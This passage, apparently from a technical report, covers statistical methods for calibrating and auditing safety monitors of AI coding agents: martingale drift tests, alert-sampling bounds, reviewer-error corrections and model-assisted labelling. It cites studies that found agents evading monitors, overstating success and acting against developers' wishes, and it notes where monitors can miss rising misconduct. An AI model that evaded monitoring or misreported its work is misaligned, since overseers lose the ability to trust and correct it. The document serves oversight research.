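An ordinary test martingale raises an alarm at any detectable change in the scores, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a martingale with weights to avoid alarms over harmless changes. The method monitors a model that predicts an outcome from inputs, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from age and test results.

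WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One is computed from the inputs alone, so it needs no outcomes. When it signals that the inputs have changed, WATCH trains a small classifier to distinguish the old inputs from the new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale, which tracks the model's errors, then uses weighted p-values based on these estimates. If the weights fully account for the change, the weighted p-values are evenly spread and the main martingale does not tend to grow. If it reaches a limit c anyway, either the inputs have changed too much for weighting to correct, or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In the second case, the input martingale will often have stayed low, which helps to identify the cause.

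By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c if the weights are correct and the p-values are independent of one another. A revised version of the paper adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the next observation must not depend on the order of the past observations, given their values. Prinster and colleagues' setting meets this condition because it assumes independent observations. Agent logs may not meet it, because an agent that has just failed at a task is likely to try it again.

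In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed without making the predictions less reliable. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed instead, WATCH took about 116 observations on average to detect it, roughly the same as an ordinary martingale. A method that tracked the error rate directly took 537. On images, WATCH raised an alarm at a severe change in brightness but not at a slight one.

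To use WATCH in the same way, a safety team would have to review 50,000 traces a week to learn whether each was harmful. It could avoid this by treating the suspicion score as the outcome and the kind of task as the input. The main martingale would then raise an alarm when traces of the same kind began to score differently. This would filter out changes in the mix of work, but a new version of the agent could still trigger an alarm by raising every score, even if it did nothing wrong. WATCH could also miss a rise in misconduct if criminals brought in more security work that scored like ordinary security work, because the weights would adjust to the new mix.

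*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the error rate itself, using the same kind of betting process as Dubey and Huo but with the highest acceptable error rate, ε, in place of the allowance. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the chance of an error, given everything that happened before, never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the data shift, even if the traces aren't independent.

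The labels the team needs depend on which errors it counts. For the FPR, verdicts on the alerts are again enough. If misses also count as errors, the team needs a verdict on every trace. Timans and colleagues counted both false alarms and misses in an experiment where a detector had to pick out house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles. They ran a separate betting process for each candidate threshold. As they raised the share of house numbers step by step, more and more thresholds failed the test, until none remained. A simple running average of the errors reacted sooner but rejected too many thresholds that were still acceptable.

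The condition on the error rate must hold at every moment, not just on average. If an agent retries a harmless migration forty times and the first attempt raises a false alarm, the next attempt will probably raise one too. The chance of an error given the past is then far above 1%, and the test may raise an alarm even though the month's FPR is on target.

The guarantee also covers each threshold separately, so the more acceptable thresholds the team tests, the more likely at least one is to fail the test. A threshold that has passed so far may still be unsafe, because a small rise in the error rate takes time to detect. Suppose the target is 1 in 50,000, which amounts to one false alarm a week, and the actual rate doubles to two. Even with the best possible stake, the wealth would take about eight weeks to reach 20, the limit for a 5% false alarm rate in the test itself.

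A second model can supply some of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a small number of human labels with a larger number of predicted ones. In a test on a question-answering language model, the method significantly reduced the average time to an alarm when the data drifted, and the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

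### Combining the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Labels needed | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole past weeks | The next week's change resembles earlier ones | Enough review to remove harmful traces near the threshold | A bound on the next week's rate, at a confidence limited by the number of weeks | Few weeks to learn from |
| Weighted traces | Small drift, or familiar kinds of task in a new mix | The same, plus each trace's kind of task if weights depend on it | An FPR close to the target on average | Uneven weights limit how small a p-value can be |
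| Adaptive conformal inference | None about the data | A verdict on every alert, or none if it only fixes the share flagged | The long-run average rate | Without verdicts, it absorbs lasting misconduct |
| WATCH | Weights can correct for harmless shifts | The outcome of every prediction, but none for the test on inputs | A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm about a shift | A harmless shift that weights can't correct still raises an alarm |
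| Monitoring the error rate | None about the shift | A verdict on every alert for the FPR, on every trace if misses count | A limit on the chance of ever wrongly rejecting a given threshold | Slow to notice small increases in rare errors |

These methods can offset one another's weaknesses. In the running example, the team could use last week's traces to set a moving threshold, which keeps the queue at about 500 alerts, while still running the original threshold in the background. Khilar similarly advises providers to keep a frozen copy of the calibration data alongside the one they update. Suppose the original threshold would now flag 900 traces a week. The moving threshold is then higher, and about 400 traces a week score between the two. Reviewers can read some of those 400 to find out whether they come from a new kind of harmless work or a new kind of misconduct. If the work is harmless,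 the team can recalibrate on the new traffic. If it is misconduct, the team should return to the original threshold until reviewers have removed the harmful traces from the calibration logs.

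## Checking the rate by reviewing a random sample of alerts

After a week ends, its alerts form a fixed list. The team can estimate what share of them were false by having people review a random sample from the list. The only randomness is in the draw, which the team controls, so drift in the scores doesn't matter. Tuning the threshold on the same logs doesn't matter either, as long as the team draws the sample after fixing the threshold. Forty retries of a failing migration would invalidate many of the earlier bounds, but here they count as forty entries on the list.

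Every alert must have the same chance of selection, because the 100 highest-scoring alerts, or the first 100 of the week, may have a very different FDP from the rest.

In the running example, a sample of 100 from the 504 alerts would contain about one true alert. If it contained none, the team could be 95% confident that at least 97% of the week's alerts were false. The strict threshold produces only about five alerts a week, so the team can review them all. Sampling is most useful when the queue is long and many alerts are true. For example, suppose a second monitor raises 900 alerts a week and looks for a kind of misconduct that appears in 2% of traces.

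### An exact bound from 100 reviews

Reviewers label 100 of the 900 alerts and find 10 false alarms. The natural estimate of the FDP is 10%, but a list with a higher share of false alarms could also produce 10 by luck. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest share that is still plausible. For x false alarms among n reviewed alerts, it is the value of q that solves

Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to x,

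where δ is the accepted chance of error. The left-hand side is the probability of finding x or fewer false alarms if a share q of all alerts were false. For 10 among 100, this probability is 58% if q is 10%, 9.9% if q is 15%, and 5% if q is 16.4%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most 16.4% of the week's alerts, or about 147, were false. This is the same binomial sum that gave the Beta bound for a threshold, with reviewed alerts in place of calibration traces.

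If the team also wants a lower limit, it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives a range from 4.9% to 17.6%. The formula is for an endless list, so accounting for the real length of 900 makes the limits slightly tighter.

### Letting the sample grow

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires a sample size fixed in advance. If the team recalculates the bound after every review and stops when it looks good enough, the chance that the bound is wrong will exceed 5%. A confidence sequence lets the team stop whenever it likes. It gives a range after each review, and there is a stated probability that every range in the series contains the true rate.

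Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct one for exactly this situation, a fixed list that someone reads in random order. In its simplest form, the team starts by treating every possible number of false alarms on the list as equally likely. After t reviews with x false alarms, it keeps a number k in the range as long as

P(exactly x false alarms in t reviews, if the list contains k) > δ/(t + 1).

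This works because, under the equal starting weights, every count from 0 to t has the same probability, 1/(t + 1). Dividing this by the count's probability under the true k gives a test martingale. When δ is 5%, the true k can drop out of the range only if the martingale reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

The table shows the upper end of the 95% range if one in ten reviewed alerts is false. Both columns allow for the list having only 900 alerts.

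| Alerts reviewed | False alarms found | Upper limit, sample size fixed in advance | Upper limit, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17.2% | 22.1% |
| 200 | 20 | 14.4% | 17.8% |
| 300 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.9% |

*RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits. Auditors keep drawing ballots until every value in the confidence range is consistent with the announced result, and they can draw more afterwards without weakening the guarantee. If the safety team wanted to show that at most 20% of its alerts were false, and 10% of the reviewed alerts were false, it could stop after about 140 reviews.

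### Next week's alerts and new thresholds

The bound covers only the 900 alerts on the list, so it is not a forecast for next week's traffic. The team can repeat the audit every week, but each audit covers a week that has already passed.

As with calibration logs, the team can't certify the monitor with labels it has already used to improve the monitor. Suppose the ten false alarms in the sample came from ten different scripts, and the team sets the monitor to ignore those scripts. The other 90 reviewed alerts contain no false alarms, so the Clopper-Pearson bound computed from them would be 3.3%. But if most scripts raise only one or two false alarms, nearly all of the roughly 80 false alarms among the 800 unreviewed alerts came from other scripts, so the FDP among the unreviewed alerts is still about 10%.

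To certify the changed monitor, the team can run it on the same week and review a fresh random sample of the alerts it raises. This gives a new bound on the false alarm rate for that week, but does not predict the rate in later weeks. The bound is valid even though the team tuned the monitor on that week, because the new sample played no part in the tuning.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they misjudge 5% of benign alerts and 5% of harmful ones. In the list of 900 alerts, 10% of which are false, they would call 14% false. This error is tolerable because it makes the monitor look only somewhat worse than it is.

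In the original running example, the effect is much larger. If the team read all 504 alerts, it would on average wrongly confirm 25 of the 500 false alarms and recognise 3.8 of the four true ones, so it would count about 29 true alerts instead of four. The FDP would seem to be 94.3% instead of 99.2%, and this difference of about five percentage points means the team would report seven times as much misconduct as the monitor caught.

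There is a standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Let θ be the true share of harmful alerts, q₁ the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful one, and q₀ the chance that a reviewer clears a benign one. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share p that reviewers call harmful is q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when verdicts are little better than guesses. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.9, but true alerts are so rare that small errors in the numerator greatly change the estimate. If the team uses the correct figure of 5% for the share of benign alerts that reviewers misjudge, it gets the correct answer, four true alerts. If it uses 5.5%, it gets about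 one, and at 6% it gets a negative number. Measuring a 5% error rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 traces already known to be benign.

A second review of each confirmed alert is more practical. If two reviewers err independently and both must confirm an alert, they wrongly confirm only about one of the 500 false alarms and still recognise 3.6 of the four true alerts on average. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a migration that confuses one reviewer may well confuse the other.

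Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as misconduct. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had two researchers label 100 cases in which a coding agent went against a developer's wishes. The researchers agreed in 92% of cases on whether and how the problem was resolved, but in only 71% on how severe the damage was. If a team counts an alert as true only above some level of severity, its FDP may depend heavily on who reviews the alerts. The team could report two figures, one counting an alert as true only if both reviewers confirm it and one counting it as true if either does.

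### Two audits of coding-agent sessions

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer pushed back against the agent, which produced 29,896 records. They read a random sample of 100 and found recurring errors, such as records of behaviour that the developer hadn't objected to. They therefore had the model check each record against its evidence, and it kept only 16,118 (53.9%).

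Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records, drawn at random. They disagreed on six and settled those by discussion. They estimated that 93% of the remaining records were genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%), so the FDP was about 7% and plausibly as high as 11%. Because they drew this sample after adding the second pass, the estimate describes the final list.

Zhang's team checked precision less directly in the study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions. The language model Opus 5 judged each session against written rubrics for monitor evasion and for overstating success. The team ran the rubrics on 100 randomly sampled sessions, spot-checked the cases the model rated severe, and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. They rewrote the rubrics over several rounds. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, reviewed the cases where the two models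 disagreed, and revised the rubrics again.

This tuning probably removed many false positives, but Zhang doesn't report what share of the final severe cases people confirmed. In the main dataset, SWE-chat, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, or about 95 cases. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions as severe, about half of those cases would be false. People could read all 95 in a few days to find out how many are.

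One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases. That would not affect an audit of the 95 listed cases, since the audit concerns only those cases, but it makes the 1.9% rate a poor estimate of how often other users' agents evade monitoring.

### Cases the monitor missed

A sample of alerts contains no information about traces that raised no alert. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an extreme example from an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate meant to catch failures flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, but people who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. An audit of the alerts would have had nothing to sample, and the Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover a true rate from a count of zero. The gate missed the defects partly because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. It didn't use the output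 of a language-model judge, which wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations.

To find missed cases, the team also has to sample unflagged traces, and when harm is rare, it has to review very many of them. In the running example, about one of the roughly 49,500 unflagged traces each week is harmful. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no harmful ones, nearly 50 of the rest could still be harmful. To be 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than five, they would have to read about 19,500 without finding any.

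Running the monitor on known cases takes less work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test on 21 real internal transcripts that people had labelled as severity 3. The monitor classified each one ten times and gave it severity 3 or above 97.6% of the time. For another 63 transcripts on the borderline of severity 3, the figure was 69%. The monitor therefore recognises such cases fairly reliably, but these results may overstate its catch rate in real traffic. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has rated severity 3 or 4. If the 21 transcripts came from that queue, the test would leave out severe cases that the monitor had rated lower.

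### Combining human and model labels

A language model can label all 900 alerts for much less than people would charge, but its errors would bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use such labels without this bias. In its experiments, confidence intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value in every application.

The method uses the human sample to measure the model's bias and subtract it. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated FDP is

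λ × (share of unreviewed alerts the model calls false) + (share of reviewed alerts people call false) − λ × (share of reviewed alerts the model calls false),

where λ sets how much the model's labels count. Suppose the model calls 15% of the 800 unreviewed alerts false. On the 100 reviewed ones, it calls 14% false and people call 10% false. With λ = 1, the estimate is 15% + 10% − 14%, or 11%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, because the model's average error on a random sample is the same as on the rest of the list, apart from chance. If λ is 0, only the human labels count.

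The model helps more when its labels correlate more closely with human ones. If the correlation is ρ and λ is well chosen, the interval's width is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ²). Suppose the model mislabels 5% of benign and 5% of harmful alerts, as the reviewers did earlier. On the list where 10% of alerts are false, its correlation with perfect human labels is 0.78, and the interval shrinks by 37%. On the 504 alerts of the original example, where only four are true, the correlation is 0.34 and the interval shrinks by 6%.

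A weak model can even make the estimate worse, because the team has to estimate the best λ from the same few human labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for normally distributed data and n human labels, the correlation between the model's outputs and the human labels has to be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid this. That is about 0.1 for 100 labels. Verdicts on alerts are yes or no, so this figure is only a rough guide, but most usable judges should meet it.

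Model labels can also guide which alerts people review. A team could send doubtful alerts to reviewers more often than clear ones, then weight each verdict by one over the alert's chance of selection, so that an alert with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a confidence sequence, so the team can stop reviewing at any time. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to get a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

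Their guarantee assumes that items arrive independently from an unchanging distribution, and agent logs do not arrive that way. A team could meet this assumption by waiting until the week is over and drawing alerts at random, with replacement, from the finished list. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) starts from a fixed dataset, so it is closer to the team's situation. Its method uses predictions to choose which records people verify, and it typically reached its target precision with far fewer checks than other methods that allow stopping at any time.
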